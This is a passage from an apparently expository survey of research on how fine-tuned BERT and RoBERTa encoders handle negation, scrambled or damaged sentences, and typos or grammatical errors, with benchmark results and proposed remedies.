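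Tan and Blanco fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI, and each model got 6% of the negated test examples right. A model can score this far below chance only by correctly identifying which noun is broader and then answering as if "not" were absent. When trained on the benchmark's own examples instead, the encoders were nearly perfect, scoring above 99% on several test subsets.

The gap seems to come from the task's training data. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, as every negated MoNLI example does. Three older types of network that started from simple word vectors and had none of BERT's pretraining also scored below chance on the negated examples after training on SNLI, at 23%, 38% and 39%. BERT had learned more about nouns than these networks, but it applied what it had learned the wrong way round more consistently, so it scored even further below chance.

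More negation in the training data isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues added MNLI, which has about 18,000 examples with negation in both sentences, and the results hardly changed. Those examples may seldom require a model to reverse an entailment, so a model could learn to classify them without learning the rule that MoNLI tests.

#### Understanding or a learned pattern?

Geiger and colleagues designed their training set so that a model that had only memorised answers for particular nouns would fail the test. The 1,002 training examples use nouns such as "person", "instrument" and "food", while the 200 test examples use others, such as "dog", "building" and "ball".

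Since every example in the negated part contains "not", a model trained only on those examples could still learn to ignore the word and answer "entailment" whenever the first sentence has the broader noun. BERT's 96.7% after such training is equally consistent with this shortcut and with real use of negation.

The model that Geiger and colleagues first trained on SNLI is better evidence. It scored 90.0% on the negated examples and still scored 90.5% on SNLI, so it didn't reverse all its answers. But it may have responded to the unusual format, two sentences that differ in a single noun, rather than to the word "not". The MoNLI examples without negation would test this directly, because they have the same format, but the main results don't include the retrained model's accuracy on them. The swaps of internal vectors described earlier do suggest that the model uses negation, though only for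 some groups of examples.

ScoNe, a later test built from MoNLI, makes the shortcut useless. It has six kinds of sentence pair in equal numbers, and negation reverses the answer in only two of them. In the other four, there is no negation, the negation applies to something else, or two negations cancel out. A model that ignored negation would therefore be right two thirds of the time, and one that always reversed its answer, one third. After training on SNLI, Tan and Blanco's BERT-large scored 62.8% and RoBERTa-large 64.4%, close to the score for ignoring negation. After training on ScoNe's own examples, encoders were again nearly perfect.

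So encoders can learn a rule that depends on what the negation applies to and carries over to new nouns. If understanding "not" means following that rule in sentences of this kind, the fine-tuned encoders understand it. The result doesn't show that they would apply the rule to a different kind of inference, or to longer text where the negation is one detail among many.

### Questions about a passage

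In question answering, fine-tuned encoders do worse when the answer depends on a negated phrase. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci (2020), in *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, tested the base versions of these models on conversations about a text. In one story, something floating in the water looks like a bird's belly but turns out to be a bottle. When the question is what looked like a bird's belly, a model that overlooks the negation answers "a bird's belly".

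BERT's F1 was 68.9 on the 436 questions with answers in negated text and 76.9 overall, while RoBERTa's was 72.9 and 81.2. Some of the eight-point gap may come from other differences between the questions, because the comparison doesn't use minimal pairs. Still, a model that always ignored negation would probably have scored much lower on the negated questions.

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a stricter test with 14,182 questions and more than 200 negation cues. Crowd workers chose a Wikipedia passage containing a negation and rewrote it in three ways. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, a scope edit changes what the negation applies to, and an affirmative edit removes the negation. The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for the original passage and each edit.

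One group concerns a university whose faculty includes many members of learned academies. The question is whether most of the faculty at any school other than Rockefeller University belong to the National Academy of Science or Engineering.

| Version | Content of the passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% are members, the highest share in the country "with the exception of" Rockefeller | No |
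| Paraphrase edit | The same, with "other than" Rockefeller | No |
| Scope edit | 33% are not members; the rest of the passage is unchanged | Yes |
| Affirmative edit | 33% are members, the highest share in the country, "including" Rockefeller | No |

In the scope edit, the other 67% must be members, so members are a majority at this university. A model that always answers "no" gets three of the group's four answers right without using the negation, so Ravichander and colleagues also measured group consistency, which counts a group only if all four answers are correct. The correct answer changed for 70.6% of questions after scope edits and for 77.7% after affirmative edits, so a model that gives the same answer every time will rarely get a whole group right.

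| | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| BERT-large | 46.3% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 13.6% |
| Model given only the question and the negation cue | 56.8% | 14.9% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

Tan and Blanco's 2026 results are almost the same, with 46.8% and 2.2% for BERT-large and 54.1% and 12.7% for RoBERTa-large. Neither encoder beats a model that is never given the passage, although that model is about twice their size and was also trained on 20 other question-answering datasets.

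BERT-large's 2.2% is weak evidence that it can't process negation, because it does no better on passages without the negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* reports its accuracy as 49.4% on the original passages and 47.8% on the affirmative edits. BERT-large seems not to have learned the task at all. The task is hard to learn because the passages average about 130 words, many questions need common sense, and there are only 5,832 training questions.

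RoBERTa-large offers better evidence, because it reached 64.9% accuracy and 29.6% consistency in the same 2025 study. Its accuracy was almost the same on the original passages (66.6%) and the affirmative edits, which remove the negation (65.6%), but about six points lower on the scope edits, which change what the negation applies to (60.7%). It answered both the original and the paraphrase correctly for 61.9% of questions, but both the original and the scope edit for only 41.4%. These results suggest that the model has some trouble identifying what a negation applies to, in addition to its general difficulty with the questions.

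The same model scored 54% or 65% on the same test, depending on how researchers fine-tuned it. This 11-point difference is about as large as some of the gains later reported for negation-focused training, so those gains depend heavily on the baseline.

Some cues are also harder than others. In Tan and Blanco's experiments, RoBERTa-large answered 57.2% of questions correctly when the cue was a single word such as "not", but only 51.3% when it was an affix, as in "unknown". BERT-large scored almost the same on both, as one would expect from a model close to guessing.

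### Search and similarity

Many search systems use an encoder to turn the query and each document into separate vectors, then rank the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Two documents that differ only by a "not" may have almost the same vector because they share nearly all their words. In that case, the system can't reliably distinguish hotels with a pool from hotels without one.

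NevIR, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether retrieval systems handle negation. Each example has two queries and two documents, and each query matches a different document. A system that ignores negation prefers the same document for both queries, so it gets exactly one right. Tan and Blanco treated each query as a separate choice between the two documents, so such a system would score 50%. After fine-tuning on NevIR's training set, BERT-large chose correctly 69.7% of the time and RoBERTa-large 73.8%.

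A stricter score, closer to the benchmark's original purpose of testing negation, would count a set only if the model picks the right document for both queries. If a share p of the individual choices is correct, the share of sets with both correct must lie between 2p − 1 and p. That range is 39% to 70% for BERT-large and 48% to 74% for RoBERTa-large. A model that ignored negation would score zero, so the fine-tuned encoders clearly use it, but they still pick the wrong document for more than a quarter of the queries.

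A sentence encoder used for search should often place a sentence close to its negation. Someone who wants to know whether coffee causes cancer needs to find the articles that conclude it doesn't. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) retrained a sentence encoder to place sentences further from their negations, and its average score on 20 general retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Greater sensitivity to negation may not explain the whole drop, because retraining on any narrow set of examples can cause some forgetting.

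This closeness between a sentence and its negation is a serious fault when developers use an encoder to grade text. BERTScore and BLEURT, two common metrics built on BERT, compare a system's output, such as a translation, with a reference written by a person. In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, gave 0.67 to a sentence that paraphrased the reference but negated it. Scores mostly run from 0 to 1, so a translation that states the opposite of the original could still get a fairly high score.

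These metrics respond to negation, but too weakly. Anschütz and colleagues ran BLEURT-20 on DEMETR, a benchmark that adds controlled errors to translations and measures how much a metric's score changes.

| Change to the translation | Reaction of BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|
| Misspelled word | 0.06 |
| Word replaced with its opposite | 0.09 |
| Noun removed | 0.14 |
| Negation | 0.15 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 |
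| Words shuffled | 0.46 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 |

BLEURT-20 reacted to a reversed meaning about as strongly as to a missing noun, and only a third as strongly as to shuffled words.

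## Scrambled and incomplete sentences

*A Primer in BERTology* claims that BERT is insensitive to malformed input, which is hard to reconcile with BLEURT-20's strong sensitivity to shuffled words. The survey cited Ettinger as finding that malformed input did not change BERT's predictions, but her own figures show that it did.

### Predictions from damaged text

Besides her negation sentences, Ettinger gave BERT 34 two-sentence stories in which the first sentence holds the clue to the last word of the second. In one, a man catches a pass and scores a touchdown, and the second sentence ends in "a good game of ___". She then shuffled the words of the first sentence, averaging the results over 100 random orders, or cut the second sentence down to the two words before the blank. The table shows how often BERT predicted the word people expect.

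| | Intact | First sentence shuffled | Second sentence cut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, top word | 23.5% | 14.1% | 14.7% | 8.1% |
| BERT-large, top word | 35.3% | 17.4% | 17.6% | 10.0% |
| BERT-base, top five | 52.9% | 36.1% | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| BERT-large, top five | 52.9% | 39.2% | 32.4% | 21.3% |

Shuffling halved BERT-large's accuracy. Its top prediction must therefore have changed in at least 18% of the stories, and probably in many more, because accuracy doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another. BERT kept some correct answers, mostly where a single distinctive word is enough to identify the answer, such as "touchdown" for "football" or "checkmate" for "chess". A person reading the same shuffled text would probably give those answers too.

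To test the role of subjects and objects, she used 88 sentences like "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___", which people tend to complete with "served". She replaced the nouns with vague words, "one" for the customer and "other" for the waitress. BERT-large ranked the expected verb first in 12 of the 88 intact sentences, in five with the object replaced and in six with the subject replaced. For BERT-base, the smaller model, the count fell from 13 to 11 in both cases. This last result is the closest of hers to the survey's description, but BERT-base had little accuracy to lose on this task.

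The same sentences show that BERT is at least weakly sensitive to who did what to whom. When "customer" and "waitress" are swapped, "served" no longer fits well. BERT-large gave the expected verb a higher probability in the right order than in the wrong one for 86% of items. In the restaurant example, "served" was the top prediction in both orders, but its probability was 0.6 lower in the wrong one.

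Ettinger concluded that BERT does use word order, and that its mistakes on these sentences come from a weak grasp of events and roles. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) cited her experiment as evidence that BERT relies heavily on word order. That reading is the opposite of the survey's and much closer to her numbers.

### Scoring whole sentences

Masked models can also compare a good sentence with a bad one. They don't directly give a sentence a probability, as left-to-right models do, but Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested a substitute. A program hides each piece of the sentence in turn, reads off the log probability that the model gives to the correct piece, and adds up the results:

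PLL(W) = Σ log p(wₜ | W without wₜ)

"Masked Language Model Scoring" applied pseudo-log-likelihood to BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other breaks a rule of English. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. BERT-base scored 84.2%, BERT-large 84.8% and RoBERTa-large 86.5%, compared with 88.6% for people. GPT-2, a left-to-right model, scored 82.6%. It gave the higher score to "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill has resembled those photographs", probably because the singular name comes right before the verb. BERT, which also uses the words after the verb, gave the higher score to the version with "have".

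The researchers also converted the scores into a pseudo-perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each position. For BERT-base it was about 59 on acceptable sentences and 111 on unacceptable ones, a gap that would not appear if the model were insensitive to grammar.

*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) identifies a flaw in the method. When the tokenizer splits a word, the model predicts each piece with the others visible. "Flight" is easy to predict when "##less" follows it, so rare words get inflated scores. The paper's version also masks the later pieces of the same word. The choice of method changed results even on BLiMP, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

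*BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart of BLiMP that uses the corrected method, tests word order separately. On its 1,657 word-order pairs, the masked model RoBERT preferred the acceptable sentence 95.4% of the time, compared with 97.9% for people. Such tests only compare two sentences, so a model can pass them without having any threshold below which it treats a string as meaningless.

### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

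The evidence for insensitivity to damaged input is much stronger for fine-tuned classifiers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five datasets and damaged the test examples in nine ways. When the input was a pair of texts, they changed only one. They identified the least important half of the words by estimating how much each word contributed to the model's output. The table gives the share of damaged sentences that crowd workers found incomprehensible, and the agreement on MNLI and on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates.

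| Damage | Incomprehensible to readers | Agreement, MNLI | Agreement, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | 94% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Words in alphabetical order | 94% | 79.1% | 88.3% |
| Words in reverse order | 96% | 76.9% | 86.8% |
| Least important half deleted | 86% | 69.4% | 80.4% |
| Least important half replaced with random words | 91% | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| Least important half replaced with an important word | 100% | 49.7% | 77.1% |
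| Output of a crude phrase-translation program | 80% | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Other text copied over in alphabetical order | 95% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| One word copied over from the other text | 100% | 80.4% | 98.9% |
| Chance | | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The two copying rows give the share of pairs that the model labelled "entailment" or "duplicate" instead of a comparison with the original label, which would be meaningless without the original text. The results suggest that overlapping words are enough to trigger those labels.

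Chance is not a fair baseline for the three rows on the least important half. The program kept the words that the model had relied on most, so even a model that was working well would tend to keep its answer. Shuffling does not have this bias, and agreement after shuffling is even higher.

The classifier was also highly confident on damaged examples. Its average confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen label, was 94.6% on damaged MNLI examples and 98.3% on intact ones. The damage did affect confidence on this task, since the probability left for the other labels roughly tripled, from 1.7% to 5.4%. On QQP, average confidence barely changed, from 98.9% to 98.8%. The damage reduced one film review from a readable complaint about a by-the-numbers sequel to "a–n won do to franchise", and the model labelled both versions negative with 99.96% confidence.

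In a separate experiment, crowd workers reconstructed damaged examples as best they could and then guessed their labels. They were right on 35% of the MNLI items, compared with 77% of intact ones, and on 49% of the film reviews, compared with 83%. Both scores on damaged text are close to chance. The result for reviews is surprising if one strong word usually reveals the opinion. But the figures combine different kinds of damage, including some that leave almost nothing to reconstruct, so they don't measure how well people can label text that has only been shuffled.

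Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned models on shuffled text only and tested them on normal sentences. On MNLI, such a model reached about 97% of the usual accuracy, and on film reviews it scored 92.0%, against 94.0% after normal training. The encoder may have learned grammar during its normal pretraining, but the experiment shows that the unordered words carry nearly all the information needed to learn these tasks.

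### Which tasks suffer

Pham and colleagues compared tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language understanding tests. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, with equal numbers of each of the two labels, and changed the word order of one sentence in each example. Accuracy is therefore 100% before the reordering, and a model that gives every reordered example the same label scores 50%. The figures are averages over the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

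| Task | Words shuffled | Groups of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE, inference | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2, film reviews | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI, whether a text answers a question | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

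The models' behaviour on CoLA is close to ideal, even though their score drops sharply. Half of the examples were ungrammatical before shuffling, and the models labelled nearly all the shuffled ones ungrammatical. So the same kinds of network that keep their answers on the other five tasks can detect shuffling when the labels require it.

In tasks that compare two texts, a model can reject nonsense by choosing the negative label, since a scrambled question is not a duplicate of anything. Yet at least 66% of the "duplicate" answers on QQP and at least 79% of the positive answers on QNLI stayed the same after shuffling. These minimums assume that the model kept all of its negative answers, in which case an accuracy of p means that it kept 2p − 100% of its positive ones. If it changed some negative answers, it kept more of the positive ones.

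Swapping two nouns is in some ways a better test of understanding, because it often produces a proper sentence with a different meaning. In one example, a passage answers the question of how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When the question was changed to how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, RoBERTa still classified the passage as answering it, with 99% confidence.

To see what the models relied on, Pham and colleagues estimated each word's contribution to the prediction. In film reviews, the label was always positive when the most influential word was positive, and it was negative 94% of the time when that word was negative. They calculated that this word alone could predict at least 60% of the labels. On QNLI, they found 15 attention heads, out of 144, that link similar words across the question and the passage. Switching off those heads lowered accuracy from 100% to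 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

### A hundred shuffles of the same pair

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, set out in advance three ways a model might handle scrambled sentence pairs. Model A treats them as meaningless and always answers "neutral". Model B fails to interpret them and picks labels at random. Model C ignores word order and answers as it would for the original pair.

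They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and gave it 100 scrambled versions of each test pair, with no word left in its original position. For 98.7% of the pairs, at least one version received the correct label. This often-quoted figure reveals almost nothing about the model, because Model B, which guesses among three labels, would score even higher. Its probability of missing the correct label 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

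The average over all versions is more useful. When RoBERTa had classified the original pair correctly, it gave the right label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions, compared with 100% for Model C and about 33% for Model B. When it had misclassified the original, it gave the right label to 38.3% of the scrambled versions. RoBERTa is closest to Model C, but word order changes its answer often enough to rule out a pure bag of words, a model whose output depends only on which words occur. A Chinese version of the experiment gave similar results, and older networks without BERT-style pretraining kept even more of their correct answers.

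The researchers also had two specialists in inference label 200 scrambled pairs. One was right on 58% and the other on 38%. RoBERTa scored 100% on these pairs, but only because the researchers had picked versions that it labelled correctly. On the half whose originals RoBERTa had also labelled correctly, the better specialist scored 65%, not far below RoBERTa's average of 70.7% for such pairs. The comparison is loose, since the specialists' pairs may have been easier than average, but it gives little reason to think that no human can label scrambled pairs well.

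### When the words are enough

A model that keeps its answer may be reasoning from what is left of the sentence. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how much is left. They trained a network to put scrambled Wikipedia sentences back in order, and for each test sentence s and its scrambled version t they estimated

pmi(s; t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

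Here p(s) is the probability a language model gives the sentence, and q(s | t) is the probability the reordering network gives the original order. The value is high when the unordered words nearly determine the sentence, as in "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam could be the one throwing. The network restored 94.8% of sentences of this type, but only 50.6% of those like "Sam beats John", where either name could come first.

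RoBERTa kept its answer more often when the original word order was easier to recover. The strength of this effect is uncertain because its 95% interval just includes zero, and the effect varied a lot between tasks. Recoverability made almost no difference for film reviews and paraphrases. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and COPA (questions about causes and effects), RoBERTa's answers were much less stable when the order was harder to recover. On RTE, its answers were close to random for the least recoverable sentences.

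*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that repairs shuffled sentences. The program starts from a random order, cuts the text at a few points, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. Random shuffling lowered the models' scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but after the repair the loss was small or absent. A good language model can therefore infer most of the information in the original order from the words alone, at least for these tasks.

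If a program can usually rebuild the sentence, an unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong, which is another reason to doubt the standard that Gupta and colleagues set. The high confidence is still unjustified, though, because some sentences can be rebuilt in more than one way. For example, Chen and colleagues' network turned a question about what Donald Trump's presidency would mean for India into one about what would happen to the US if he became president of India.

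*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) found that some benchmarks outside GLUE do require word order. Results on ANLI, a set of inference questions designed to be difficult for such models, also suggest that order matters. Sinha and colleagues report that, across its three rounds, RoBERTa correctly labelled only 39–48% of the scrambled versions of pairs it had originally got right. Its accuracy on the original pairs was also low, so some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that any change to the sentences could upset.

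### Choosing nonsense over the right answer

In most of these experiments, nobody can say what the correct answer to a scrambled question is. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoided this weakness in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* by leaving the correct answer intact and scrambling other things.

They first tested how well BERT could learn from damaged questions by fine-tuning it on them and then testing it on normal ones from several datasets. These included RACE-M, which has four options per question, and MCScript, which covers everyday activities and has two.

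| Training material | RACE-M | MCScript |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.6% | 87.7% |
| Passages shuffled | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| Passages removed | 48.1% | 76.8% |
| Passages and questions removed | 41.9% | 72.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 50.0% |

On MCScript, BERT learned nearly as much from shuffled passages as from readable ones. Even a model trained only on the answer options did far better than chance. Much of the problem therefore comes from the datasets, whose wrong options evidently differ from the right ones in ways unrelated to the passage. RACE-M depends more on readable text, and shuffling its passages lowered the score by 12 points.

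The results of the second experiment are harder to attribute to the datasets alone. Si and colleagues trained BERT normally this time, but tested it with each wrong option replaced by a random sentence from the passage, shuffled into gibberish. The correct option stayed readable, so a person could pick it without looking at the passage. BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 48.3% on RACE-M and from 87.7% to 14.5% on MCScript. MCScript questions have only two options, so BERT chose the gibberish 85.5% of the time.

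Appending a scrambled mixture of the question and the wrong options to the passage did similar harm, lowering accuracy on RACE-M to 41.0%. In both cases the gibberish increased the overlap between the passage and a wrong option. Every option had been readable during training, so BERT could use shared words, but not readability, to tell right options from wrong ones. This insensitivity to malformed input is real, but the classifier seems to have acquired it during fine-tuning.

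A similar fault appears on well-formed sentences. In the test set HANS, the second sentence of each pair uses only words from the first. For example, "The cat behind the dog slept" contains "the dog slept" but doesn't entail it. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, report that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI answered "entailment" for almost all the non-entailed pairs of this kind, and was right on only 0.6% of them.

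### Teaching a classifier to reject nonsense

Calibration, a possible fix for the high confidence, adjusts a model's probabilities until they match how often it is right. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard calibration methods on MNLI. The best of them cut the calibration error on normal text from 0.11 to 0.05, but agreement on reordered text only fell from 82% to 80%. One of the methods, temperature scaling, cannot change agreement because it divides all of the model's scores by the same number, which leaves the top label unchanged.

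They then compared three ways of rejecting bad input. The simplest rejects any example on which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The second trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the labels when the text is damaged, then applies a threshold. The third adds an "invalid" label and trains the model on damaged examples with that label. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on intact examples, followed by the share of damaged examples that the model caught.

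| | No remedy | Threshold only | Even spread, then threshold | "Invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% / none | 83.4% / 58.0% | 86.1% / 89.2% | 85.4% / 97.1% |
| QQP | 90.7% / none | 90.3% / 29.2% | 90.3% / 88.7% | 90.1% / 95.2% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% / none | 90.4% / 35.8% | 92.7% / 95.4% | 92.8% / 96.4% |

The "invalid" label detects the largest share of damaged inputs on all three tasks but lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the application. An automatic essay marker should refuse scrambled text, but a search engine has to accept queries like "hotel pool cheap Lisbon", which a model trained this way might well reject.

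Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled pairs, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI (90.8%, up from 90.5%). The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Random guessing would have left that share near 100%, so the model must have given nearly all scrambled pairs the same label, which was right about a third of the time. This made it similar to Model A, though its fixed label was not necessarily "neutral".

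Pham and colleagues tried a milder remedy that adds no label. They first trained RoBERTa to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on the task as usual. All the models learned to spot the swaps with about 95% accuracy, even when trained only on the text of a small dataset like RTE. Their success with so little text suggests the pretrained encoder already had the necessary information about order. After fine-tuning, the share of correct answers that stayed the same when the words were shuffled was 64% on RTE, down from 81%, and 82% on QNLI, down from 91%. Accuracy on normal text was almost unchanged. Both shares are still well above 50%, so the classifiers became more sensitive to order but did not learn to reject nonsense reliably.

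Forced Invalidation, a method from Al-Negheimish and colleagues, also uses an "invalid" label but trains it only on reordered text, with single words, pairs or groups of three moved around. The models caught at least 92% of reordered inputs on every task that included the label, and wrongly rejected between 0.07% and 3.15% of normal ones. A model trained on MNLI also caught reordered questions from ANLI, which it had never seen. On the HANS pairs described above, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. Those sentences are well formed, so the training evidently also made the model somewhat less likely to infer entailment from shared words.

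### Damage the model has not seen

A remedy is of limited use if it works only on the kinds of damage in its training data. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained models with the "invalid" label on one kind of damage at a time and tested them on the others. The table shows the share of damaged examples the models caught in some of these tests.

| Trained on | Shuffled | Half deleted | Half replaced at random | Phrase-translation output |
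|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 99.6% | 32.9% | 49.5% | 52.3% |
| Alphabetical order | 99.4% | 29.3% | 41.5% | 49.3% |
| Other text copied in alphabetical order | 67.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Half deleted | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.9% | 42.0% |
| Half replaced at random | 49.2% | 19.3% | 99.1% | 65.2% |

A model that learns to reject one kind of reordering rejects other kinds too, but it fails to reject about two thirds of the sentences with half their words missing. Forced Invalidation may have the same weakness, since its training and tests involve only reordering.

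Training on deletions carries over much better, and the model trained this way also caught 94% of shuffled sentences. This may be because deleting half of the words, like shuffling them, breaks up grammar and puts words next to unusual neighbours. However, the published results don't include how many normal sentences each model rejected, so the deletion-trained model's success could come partly from rejecting too many sentences.

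No model detected more than about 65% of the phrase-translation output without training on it. Crowd workers also found this type of corruption comprehensible most often. One example, "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning", is nearly grammatical but has almost no meaning. A filter trained on jumbled words will probably miss such sentences.

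## Misspelled and ungrammatical text

A classifier that keeps its answer when a sentence's words are reordered may still change it because of one misspelled word. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels the film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" positive, but switches to negative when "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful". Readers can still understand the word, so the label should stay the same. This is over-sensitivity, the opposite of the insensitivity that *A Primer in BERTology* describes.

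### What a typo does to the input

BERT's vocabulary includes "nature", so the tokenizer keeps the word whole. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) show that it splits the typo "natuee" into several pieces. The last pair in the table comes from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020).

| Spelling | Pieces that BERT receives |
|---|---|
| nature | nature |
| natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |
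| rather | rather |
| rathee | rat, ##hee |
| robustness | robust, ##ness |
| robustnesss | robust, ##ness, ##s |

WordPiece splits "natuee" into three pieces, starting with "nat", the longest match from the left. None of the pieces is related to nature, and BERT doesn't use the vector it learned for "nature" during pretraining. An extra letter at the end of a word does less harm because the earlier pieces stay the same.

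This splitting can't fully explain BERT's trouble with typos, although Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was the cause. BERT also splits rare words badly, and the models that Truong and colleagues fine-tuned still recognised negated words whose prefixes had been lost. A network can learn what an odd sequence of pieces stands for if it sees the sequence often enough, but BERT's mostly edited training text would rarely have contained "nat, ##ue, ##e".

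### Random typos and chosen typos

Kumar and colleagues studied how ordinary typing errors affect BERT-base, partly because they were building a WhatsApp system to screen job candidates. They replaced a fixed share of characters, picked at random, with characters from neighbouring keys. They did this in both the training and the test data, then fine-tuned BERT-base on the noisy text for each task. The scores are F1 for the two sets of film reviews and correlation with human ratings for sentence similarity.

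| Characters replaced | STS-B similarity | SST-2 reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2.5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Because these rates apply to each letter, the share of words with typos is much higher. At a 10% rate, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing a typo, and few people make that many. The results at 2.5% are probably a better guide to everyday use. At that rate, about one five-letter word in eight has a typo, and the losses are three to eight points.

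Sun and colleagues compared how typos in different words affected BERT-base, which had learned the task from clean text. They ranked the words in each review by gradient, a measure of how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the model's loss. A program then added realistic keyboard errors to the highest-ranked words, the lowest-ranked words, or random words.

| Typos per review | Most important words | Least important words | Random words |
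|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

(A second table in the paper gives 70.3% for one typo in the most important word.)

For the last column, the program chose words at random, but it tried several typos in each word and stopped as soon as one changed the label. The results therefore don't show the effect of careless typing. Ten typos lowered accuracy to 39.3%, whereas meaningless noise should push it towards 50%, because the two labels are roughly equally common. The first column levels off at 53% because the program kept returning to words it had already misspelled.

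Typos hurt question answering even more. On SQuAD, where the model must find the exact answer in a passage, one typo in the question's most important word cut exact matches from 80.4% to 23.6%. A typo in the least important word cut them to 41.8%.

Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With five typos in each of 100 sentences, they noticed something wrong in about 19 sentences when the errors were in the words most important to BERT, and in 41 when they were in the least important ones. This test didn't measure whether people understood the sentences. Pruthi and colleagues checked understanding more directly, using 50 reviews that a model had misclassified because of typos they added. The sentiment was intact in 48 of them, so the model should have kept its answer.

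The most carefully chosen typos came from a program that tried every permitted edit to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, skipping common function words, until one changed the label. One edit per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. The two lower figures are the share of reviews for which the program found no damaging typo. They are relevant to spam filters, because spammers misspell words on purpose, but random errors are a fairer test for a company sorting customers' emails.

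### Grammatical errors

The gap between random errors and errors chosen to hurt the model is even wider for grammar. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, collected eight kinds of mistake from student essays at the National University of Singapore. They inserted these into test examples that a fine-tuned model had classified correctly. One program placed errors at random, in the same proportions as in the essays. Another searched for the errors that hurt the model most. The table gives the share of examples whose predicted label changed.

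| Task | BERT, random | BERT, chosen | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, paraphrases | 3.7% | 31.3% | 3.0% | 20.5% |
| MNLI, inference | 6.6% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 20.7% |
| QNLI, whether a text answers a question | 2.3% | 25.4% | 1.9% | 19.8% |
| SST-2, film reviews | 4.7% | 33.5% | 3.5% | 31.1% |

Random grammatical errors did little harm, even at more than twice the rate in the students' essays. Deliberately chosen errors changed roughly four to eleven times as many labels as random ones, although they altered fewer words (7–10%, compared with 13–15%). A more thorough search for harmful errors overturned about 59% of BERT's correct answers on paraphrases and film reviews.

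Poor word choice was the most common error in the successful attacks, followed by subject-verb disagreement. On MNLI, these made up 43% and 21% of the errors used against BERT, by a count of the published figures. The ranking needs some caution because the program had more chances to find a harmful word choice. It could pick from ten dictionary synonyms of a word, but for agreement it could only add or remove an ending. A loose synonym can also change the meaning of a sentence, in which case a new label may be right. The result for agreement is more worrying because "he walk" means the same as "he walks".

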